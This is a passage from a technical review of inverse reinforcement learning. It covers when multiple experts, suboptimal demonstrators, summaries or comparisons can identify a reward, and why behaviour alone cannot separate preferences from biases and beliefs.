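If the options change, as when the city closed the park route in the earlier example, pooled totals can still show that commuters' tastes differ, but not which commuters like the park.

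## Can differences between experts help to pin down a shared reward?

Experts who want the same thing may still behave differently because they work in different environments, plan over different time horizons or have different skills. An observer who knows these differences can rule out rewards that one expert's behaviour alone would leave open.

### One reward in two environments

The earlier expert moves between A and B with γ = 0.9, choosing "go" 20% of the time in A and returning from B half the time. We can shape her rewards with any two numbers, a for state A and b for state B, without changing her behaviour.

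A second expert has the same reward, patience and temperature, but when she chooses "go", she stays in A half the time. We can shape her reward too, with numbers a′ and b′, but the failures change what shaping adds to "go":

| Action | Change the first expert permits | Change the second expert permits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.1a | 0.1a′ |
| Go to B | a − 0.9b | 0.55a′ − 0.45b′ |
| Stay in B | 0.1b | 0.1b′ |
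| Return to A | b − 0.9a | b′ − 0.9a′ |

Since the experts share a reward, any change to it must be compatible with both of them. The "stay" rows require a = a′ and b = b′. The "go" row then requires 0.45a = 0.45b, so a = b, and every entry in the table equals 0.1a. The only change still possible is adding the same constant to every reward, so the two experts together leave one number free, while each alone left two.

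The second expert's choices show which reward is correct. All three rewards from the earlier example fit the first expert, but they make different predictions for the second:

| Value of ν(B) behind the reward | Second expert chooses "go" | Second expert returns from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.34% | 40% |
| −10 | 88% | 90% |

### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues proved that two soft-optimal experts identify a shared reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ in the right way, but their condition is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues replaced it with an equivalent calculation in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the block

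[I − γ₁T¹_a , I − γ₂T²_a]

and stack the blocks for all actions. The experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The matrix has 2|S| columns, one for each expert's value of each state, and the missing rank is the constant that behaviour can never reveal. In the example, the matrix is four by four and has rank three. With three experts, the required rank is 3|S| − 1.

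The condition depends only on the environments and discount factors, so a researcher can check it before observing any behaviour. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The condition also held for a grid of 100 squares in which moves went astray 20% of the time for one expert and 40% for the other.

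A matrix can have the required rank and still be close to losing it. If "go" worked 95% of the time for the second expert instead of half the time, the 0.45 in the calculation above would shrink to 0.045, and an error in her estimated choice probabilities would have ten times the effect. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin, proportional to the estimation error, for transition probabilities estimated from data.

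### Differences in patience

The experts can also share an environment and differ only in their discount factors. Suppose the second expert has γ = 0, so she considers only the immediate reward. Her choices show how the immediate rewards compare in each state. The first expert's choices depend on both immediate and future rewards, so the observer can subtract the immediate part and find how much more the first expert values being in B than in A.

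For any two different discount factors, the condition is that the matrix formed by stacking T_a₁ − T_a for every other action a has rank |S| − 1. The actions "stay" and "move" satisfy it in the two-state example. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives a related result for other forms of discounting. If two experts give different weights to the next step, there are two rewards under which one expert behaves the same way and the other behaves differently.

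These results assume that the observer knows both discount factors. That is a strong assumption about people, because the observer usually has to infer their patience and their rewards from the same choices.

### Transfer without full identification

Some ambiguity remains however many experts we observe. Suppose the reward depends partly on the weather, which nobody's actions affect. Adding the same bonus to every action on rainy days improves all of Alice's options equally, so it doesn't change her choices in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when the state includes a variable that actions do not affect.

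But this ambiguity also does no harm if the aim is to predict behaviour in a new place with its own weather. Rolland and colleagues worked out when a reward transfers without being fully identified. Imagine observing a third expert in the new environment. If her behaviour could not narrow the set of rewards any further, then every reward that fits the first two experts already gives the right policy there. In terms of rank, the condition is

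rank for three experts − rank for two experts = |S|

The third expert adds |S| unknown values, and for the equation to hold, her constraints must be just enough to determine those values and nothing else. In the two-state example, one expert is not enough for transfer, because observing a second expert in the new environment would narrow the set of possible rewards.

The researchers tested this in a grid of 100 squares with four wind directions, which gave 400 states. After four experts with different wind patterns, further experts added no information. The recovered reward was visibly different from the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for full identification, because the firm could not influence its productivity shocks. Data from two firms facing shocks of size 0.02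 and 0.04 were still enough to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known accounting figures, data from the two firms were enough to identify it exactly.

More accurate estimation cannot replace a second expert. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies transfer from a single environment, such as from a test track to city streets. It shows that estimating the reward and the new policy together makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the first step. However, the analyst must still assume the average reward in each state, and if that assumption is wrong, the forecast can be wrong however precise the estimate.

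### Less skilled experts

A fully optimal expert shows which action is best but not by how much. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a less skilled expert can help with this if the observer knows a limit ξ on how much worse she does. For example, a racing team might have data from both professionals and test drivers. Any reward under which the weaker driver's shortfall would exceed ξ can be ruled out:

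Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π₂(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξ

Here ζ(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the optimal expert's choice in state s, π₂ is the weaker expert's policy, and d(s) is her expected discounted number of visits to s. The left side is the total loss from her mistakes, and it must be below ξ for every starting state.

Suppose the experts face one choice between two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, each between 0 and 1, and behave identically afterwards. The optimal expert takes the first action, which shows only that r₁ ≥ r₂. A weaker expert who also takes the first action adds no information. If the weaker expert instead takes the second and loses at most ξ, then r₁ − r₂ ≤ ξ as well. This removes a quarter of the remaining possible rewards when ξ = 0.5 and 81% when ξ = 0.1. The most useful weaker expert therefore acts very differently from the best one but does almost as well.

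Poiani and colleagues illustrated the gain with a forest-management problem. Without weaker experts, the limit on ζ was about 10, and adding them lowered it substantially for many state-action pairs. But the researchers calculated ξ from the true reward, which an observer wouldn't know.

They also derive values of ξ that hold whatever the reward is, but these can be too loose to help. If the weaker expert is optimal for a different discount factor γ′, the formula is

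ξ = 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, this gives ξ = 10. No shortfall can exceed 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the constraint rules out nothing. At γ = 0.9, the corresponding formula for different environments is useful only if the transition probabilities differ by less than about three percentage points. A racing team could measure the gap in lap times instead, but this gap limits the shortfall only if lap time is what the drivers care about.

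Even a tight ξ does not resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, because shaping changes both experts' values by the same amount and the constraint depends only on the difference between them. For the same reason, adding a second soft-optimal expert who differs only in temperature does not help. A difference in skill shows how bad the inferior actions are, while a difference in environment or patience can show how much of an action's value comes from immediate reward.

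### No optimal expert at all

Often nobody in the data is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep only the limits on shortfall. Each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k, and a reward r survives if

best achievable average reward under r − demonstrator k's average reward under r ≤ ε_k

for every k. The averages are discounted, and the rewards for all state-action pairs are at least zero and add up to one, which fixes the scale. The central assumption is that the limits are correct, so they don't exclude any of the rewards the researchers want to recover.

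Adding a demonstrator can then shrink the set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if she spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody else visited and her limit is small enough. For example, if she spends 20% of her time on new pairs and earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs, a limit below 0.2/100 = 0.002 is sufficient.

Kim and colleagues also guarantee that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every surviving reward if either of two conditions holds. The first is that a mixture of demonstrators with small limits behaves almost optimally. The second is that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a limit that is almost exactly right and a constraint that excludes that reward. This second condition doesn't require near-optimal behaviour, so people who each know a different part of a task can together reveal how to do all of it. It is hard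 to verify, however, because it refers to the optimal policy, which nobody has observed.

A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, so demonstrations can never rule it out. The researchers therefore choose, from the rewards that remain, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy, such as acting at random.

The experiments tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. In one version, each new demonstrator knew about one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew about only one portal. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

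| Demonstrators | Growing knowledge, Kim and colleagues | Growing knowledge, maximum entropy | One portal each, Kim and colleagues | One portal each, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method barely improved in the second version because it rewards what demonstrators do often, and most of them ignored any given portal. A low score on this measure doesn't by itself show that a reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad, since a constant reward would score a perfect zero.

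A test with a small language model avoids this problem. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others. The researchers measured how often the learned model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one. A constant reward would score 50%. Their method averaged 70%, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%.

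Setting the limits is the main practical difficulty. If they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. Limits that are too tight can exclude the true reward.

### When experts do not share a reward

All of these methods assume a shared reward. With soft-optimal experts, the data can contradict this assumption. The two-state example gives four equations of rank three, so one is left over as a check. If the second expert chooses "go" 20% of the time, a shared reward implies that she returns from B 50% of the time. If she returns 80% of the time, no shared reward explains both experts, so the intersection is empty.

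Passing the check is weaker evidence, because experts with different rewards can also pass it. Suppose the first expert is indifferent between staying in B and returning, as in the first reward above. The second dislikes trying to leave A and slightly prefers staying in B, so she chooses "go" 0.34% of the time and returns 40% of the time. These rates happen to pass the check. The only shared reward that fits both experts, up to a constant, puts returning nine units above staying in B, although neither expert likes returning more than staying.

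Observing the experts in each other's environments would reveal the error. The first would choose "go" 20% of the time, whereas the shared reward predicts 0.34%. Rolland and colleagues also point out that a single expert who adapts to a change in her environment can replace two experts, which makes a shared reward much more plausible. With more experts, a researcher can fit a reward to all but one and test whether it predicts the remaining expert's behaviour.

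If a check fails, the experts may have different rewards, or the observer may have the wrong dynamics, discount factor or temperature for one of them. In the two-state example, the observer could use the spare equation to estimate the second expert's temperature, but then no equation would be left to test whether the experts share a reward.

Methods that rely on shortfall limits give no such warning, because a constant reward always satisfies every limit, so the intersection is never empty. Suppose one commuter always takes the park route and another always takes an equally fast street. Their true weights on scenery are +3 and −3, and the observer correctly believes that each is within 0.1 of optimal by their own standards. Both commuters care a great deal about scenery, but a shared weight must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which looks like a precise finding that scenery hardly matters. One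 clue to the error is that neither commuter ever varies their route, which would be surprising if they were nearly indifferent.

### When each expert supplies only a summary

These identification results use full policies or visit frequencies, so the conclusions here about summaries and partial paths are inferences from their equations, not established results.

Lazzati and Metelli define a feasible set for any feedback that translates into a constraint on the reward, and a summary with a known σ gives such a constraint. Adding experts therefore still cannot enlarge the intersection of the feasible sets.

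When the data are summaries of the experts' paths, the rank condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. It is necessary because summaries cannot identify anything about the reward that the full policies leave undetermined. It is not sufficient because summaries can contain too little information. For example, if an observer records only the share of time each of the two-state experts spends in A, the data contain two numbers, while the reward has three unknown differences. Fewer unknowns would help, as when the durations from Alice's new home identified both of her weights.

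When the observer sees only partial paths, it can use the equations for a state only if it knows both experts' choices there. Watching the two experts only in A would leave the reward undetermined, because the "go" equation also depends on how much the second expert values B. Random gaps are less serious if the observer eventually sees both experts often enough in every state.

Kim and colleagues' constraints require only one list of average features per expert if the dynamics are known and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Poiani and colleagues' constraint requires more detail because it limits the shortfall from every starting state.

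If the summary omits a relevant feature, an observer can keep every reward that satisfies the limit for at least one possible value of that feature. Suppose Alice takes the park and the street on 25% of trips each and the motorway on 50%, her weight on each minute is 0.1, and she is within one unit of optimal. If the observer has her full averages, her weight on scenery must lie between −2 and 2. If the observer has only durations, the weight can be at most 3 but has no lower bound, because the durations don't rule out that she never drove through the park.

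Summaries also make it harder to test whether the experts share a reward. In the two-state example, full policies gave the observer one more equation than needed, but two time shares give one too few. The observer would therefore have no spare equation for detecting a conflict between the experts.

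## What is lost about what the expert intended?

Observing experts in several environments can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but only if the observer knows how each expert turns a reward into behaviour. Without that knowledge, a reward can fit everything an expert does in every environment and still be the opposite of what she wants.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

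*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person using two parts. The reward R is what she wants, and the planner p, which includes her skill, biases and mistakes, turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both parts from it.

Suppose Alice takes the park road every morning. At least four pairs would explain this:

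| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | Alice likes the park |
| Takes the park road whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action she actually takes, 0 for the rest |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action she actually takes, 0 for the rest |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. Anyone could construct them for any person from just a list of what that person does. For any reward and any policy, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Observing Alice in new environments doesn't help, because the planner can also specify what she does there.

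An assistant who wants to help Alice therefore has no safe course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss that any behaviour could cause.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. Their argument has three steps:

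1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, and this takes only a short program. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Another short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy, for example by attaching a reward of zero.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

For every pair (p, R) that fits, K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, where K is complexity and c is a small constant.

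Simplicity also cannot distinguish a reward from its negative. If planner p with reward R fits the expert's behaviour, so does −p with reward −R, where −p reverses the sign of any reward before acting on it. Adding two minus signs makes the program only slightly longer. The explanation that Alice hates parks and always acts against her own wishes is therefore almost as simple as the explanation that she loves parks and drives sensibly.

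The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which these operations take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but they would have to know the true pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help.

They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, so a full explanation would need information that is not in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but the result about reversed rewards holds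 without it.

### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that preferences can still be inferred from enough data and a few minimal assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

The soft-optimal model is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that Alice hates parks, because she would then usually avoid them. But the reward log π(a | s), which rewards her for doing whatever she already does, still fits her behaviour.

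There is some evidence that such assumptions work in practice. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, published in 2006 and 2026, in which a model of preferences fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is good evidence for the planner and reward as a pair, but it can't show that the reward has the right sign, because the reversed pair makes exactly the same predictions. For that, we have to assume that people mostly pursue what they want, which seems safe for commuting but less so for addiction.

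The soft-optimal model also handles repeated mistakes badly. Suppose Alice would save time by turning left at a junction, but she daydreams and misses the turn on eight mornings out of ten. Fitting the model counts each miss as a separate choice, which implies that she prefers the longer road by log 4, or about 1.4 units. An observer who allows for daydreaming could infer her real preference, but only with some sign that she missed the turn by accident.

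### Clues that a summary removes

Such signs are often in the details of a path, and a summary may leave them out even if it keeps every feature in the assumed reward. Suppose the summary of one commute lists a closed bridge and ten minutes on the lake road. If Alice came to the bridge first, she probably took the lake road to get around it, but if she drove along the lake first, she had some other reason. The summary is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the order.

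On another morning, Alice turns towards the motorway, stops, turns round and drives through the park. The path suggests she corrected a mistake or changed her mind. The summary shows only a slow trip through the park, so she seems more tolerant of long drives than she is. The menu study lost similar information, since its model matched search times well but eye movements poorly.

Also, a choice is evidence of a preference only if the person had alternatives. Suppose Alice drives through the park on ten mornings when an equally fast street is open. With λ = 1, these trips are about 630 times as likely under a scenery weight of 3 as under a weight of zero. If the street was closed on all ten mornings, the trips are equally likely under both weights, but a count of park trips is the same in both cases.

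A learner that sees only a summary can also mistake means for ends. If Alice parks outside a bakery every day, a count of the streets she uses will suggest that she values the bakery's street, but she may want bread or only the parking space. A longer record of her path would show whether she goes into the shop. If she only wants the space, a robot that learned to value the street would still take her there after the car park moved. AILAD's agents had a related problem, as they learned to shoot and stab much as players did but won far fewer games.

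Finally, a summary may not show whether an expert is following a rule or acting on a mild dislike. Suppose Alice never drives in the ambulance lane. She may refuse on principle, or she may slightly dislike doing it and rarely have much to gain from it. If she once sat in a two-hour jam beside an empty ambulance lane, a full record would strongly favour the first explanation, but a yearly count of zero would not, because it leaves out the jam.

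The difference matters because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. If the reward function subtracts 5 units for using the lane and 0.1 for each minute of delay, an apprentice trained on it will use the lane whenever doing so saves more than 50 minutes.

### What she wants and what she believes

Even a complete path doesn't show what the expert believed. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who matches her opponent's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, based on his confident play, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but her choice is rational in both cases.

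Suppose Alice takes the motorway twice as often as the street. If she correctly believes that the motorway saves ten minutes, her penalty per minute is 0.069, as before. If she thinks it saves only two, the penalty must be five times as large, or 0.35. Both explanations fit her choices perfectly, but they predict different behaviour if a sign displayed the true times. With the smaller penalty, her choices would stay the same. With the larger one, she would take the motorway 97% of the time when choosing between it and the street.

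Rawat and Rust describe two ways to separate beliefs from preferences. The more common way is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate the beliefs from how often each outcome occurs, leaving only the reward to infer. Methods that learn from recorded transitions without a model of the environment implicitly make the same assumption.

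The other way is to assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Anderson, Rosen and co-authors (2025) did this for professional tennis players choosing where to serve. It is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After placing some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how players thought each serve would affect their chances of winning. They argue that the players served suboptimally because their beliefs were wrong. If they had assumed accurate beliefs and inferred the reward instead, they might have concluded that the players cared about something other than winning.

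This approach requires the goal to be obvious, which it rarely is when people use IRL. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they can't optimise or because they have false beliefs.

A detailed record can provide some clues. If Alice avoids the motorway for a week after every jam and then returns to it, her beliefs are probably changing, because it would be strange for her dislike of driving to rise and fall in the same pattern. Her yearly totals would not show this pattern.

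### Facts that never reached the data

An expert may also know something that the data omit. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure. Ordinary IRL would produce a reward that favours B and treats the doctors' choice as a mistake a quarter of the time. Anyone who followed that reward would give B to every patient, including those who need A.

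Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors are nearly optimal, and ask how much missing information would be needed to explain their decisions. Their method gives each episode n its own adjustment to a shared reward:

r_n(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_n(k, a)

Here x is the recorded part of the state and r̄ is the shared reward. The function κ is large when x is close to the point μ_k, so each number z_n(k, a) changes the reward for action a only in similar situations. The method has two phases:

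1. Fit the shared reward by ordinary IRL, with every z set to zero.
2. Freeze the shared reward and find small values of z that make the remaining actions look optimal.

The average size of z, found by adding up its absolute values for each episode, measures how much information may be missing, but the method cannot recover that information.

The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator, and records of how doctors treated low blood pressure in intensive care. In the navigation tasks, a hidden fact determined which way the expert turned at certain points, and the table gives accuracy only at those points.

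| Task and data | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with adjustments | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns, one hidden fact | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns, two hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one weak predictor hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
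| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The higher accuracy in the third column is expected, because the method fits each adjustment to the same actions it then has to match. The sizes of the adjustments are more informative. In navigation, the size depended on the number of hidden facts, not the number of turns. In intensive care, adding weak predictors barely changed the size, but adding all the recorded features reduced it by more than half.

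A large z can also arise when two doctors have different priorities or one of them makes mistakes, so it does not prove that information is missing. The method attributes all such variation to missing facts because it assumes that all experts are nearly optimal and share the same reward. The simulations contained real hidden facts, so they don't test whether the method would mistake a disagreement between doctors for missing data.

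### Small errors in the behaviour model

Every inference so far depends on assumptions about the expert that are at best approximately true. In 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded that very mild errors in such assumptions can lead to very large errors in the reward that IRL infers.

For example, suppose the true rewards of the expert who moves between A and B are those in the second row of the earlier table, and the observer already knows the rewards for staying in A and in B. With the correct discount factor of 0.9, the observer infers a reward of −10.6 for going to B and 9.3 for returning. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimates are −20.6 and 19.3. Both sets of rewards fit her choices perfectly, so the observer can't detect the error from the data.

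The summary function σ is also part of the assumed model, and an error in it can be just as damaging. Suppose a camera wrongly reports that Alice used the ambulance lane on 1% of her trips, and the observer assumes the camera is always right. If the lane and the ordinary road usually take equally long, the soft-optimal model gives the lane a penalty of log 99, or 4.6. At 0.1 units per minute, this implies Alice would use the lane to save 46 minutes, although in fact she never would.

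A better camera that is wrong on 0.1% of trips would give a penalty of 6.9, or 69 minutes. The estimate depends entirely on the camera's error rate, so the observer needs to measure that rate rather than record more trips, as with Alice's faulty GPS tracker. The problem is especially serious for rare actions because the inferred reward depends on the logarithm of how often an action occurs.

### Adding comparisons

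An observer can also ask the expert to compare outcomes, including some that never occur in the data. For example, Alice could say whether she would rather wait an hour in traffic or use the ambulance lane. Her answer would help the observer distinguish a rule against using the lane from a mild dislike of it, without waiting for a two-hour jam.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that learns from comparisons and demonstrations together. It turns each piece of feedback into a ranking. A comparison ranks one stretch of behaviour above another. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above everything the learning agent has done, and demonstrations of what not to do below everything the agent has done. People can also rank demonstrations against each other.

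For each item τ in a ranking, the model gives the probability that a person would choose it over everything ranked below it:

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′)))

The sum covers the lower-ranked items τ′, and β measures how reliable the feedback is. The program adjusts the reward to make all these choices likely, trains the agent on the new reward, collects more feedback and repeats. The loss is minus the log of the combined probability, plus a smoothing penalty. If it falls below log 2, each choice must have a probability above one half, so the reward agrees with every ranking.

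The usual approach is to learn a reward from demonstrations, then adjust it using comparisons. When feedback was limited, LEOPARD did significantly better than this approach and an adversarial method that uses both kinds of data. With demonstrations alone, LEOPARD did at least as well as the alternatives. Brown and colleagues also found that combining several types of feedback was often better than using only one.

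These tests show that the method uses feedback efficiently, but not how well it would work with feedback from real people. The researchers generated the comparisons with the same kind of probability formula that LEOPARD assumes, and took demonstrations from agents trained on the true reward, so the assumed model of the expert was unusually accurate. Ranking good demonstrations above everything the agent does would also be a mistake if the agent became better than its teacher.

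### Asking about uncertain features

Comparisons are more useful if the learner can identify what to ask about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to think about it.

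Their model gives each feature i an attention level β_i as well as a reward weight θ_i:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(ξ))

The demonstrations depend only on the product β_iθ_i. If the product is close to zero, the person either didn't care about the feature or wasn't paying attention to it.

To find such features, the robot compares how much each one varies between demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the feature matters and in simulations where it doesn't. It also uses a language model to estimate which features people are likely to care about in the task, so that it doesn't ask about irrelevant ones. It then tells the person which features it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with those features in mind. When it learns the final reward, it gives each set of demonstrations more weight on the features the person was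 attending to.

Merker and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and in a study where people taught a real one. Targeted questions recovered the reward significantly better than random questions or more demonstrations. People also gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than with no guidance or after watching what the robot had learned.

Variation is an imperfect guide to what the person cares about, though. If the laptop always sits at the far edge of the table, its distance from the cup will hardly vary, whether or not the person cares about that distance. The method also needs to start with a list that includes every feature that matters. It can decide what to ask without full paths, because each feature's total in each episode is enough to measure the variation. Averages over all the episodes would not show how much the features vary.

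Asking people what they want introduces errors of its own. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, note that people may not report their preferences honestly and that a question's wording can influence the answer. People can also reject some of their own preferences. If Alice stops for cigarettes every morning but wishes she didn't, her behaviour and her answers will imply different rewards, and an observer has to decide which one to act on.

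Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to answers, because answering a question is a form of behaviour. An observer still has to assume something about how Alice's answers relate to what she wants. Some of these assumptions are easy to test, for example by asking her the same question in two different ways.
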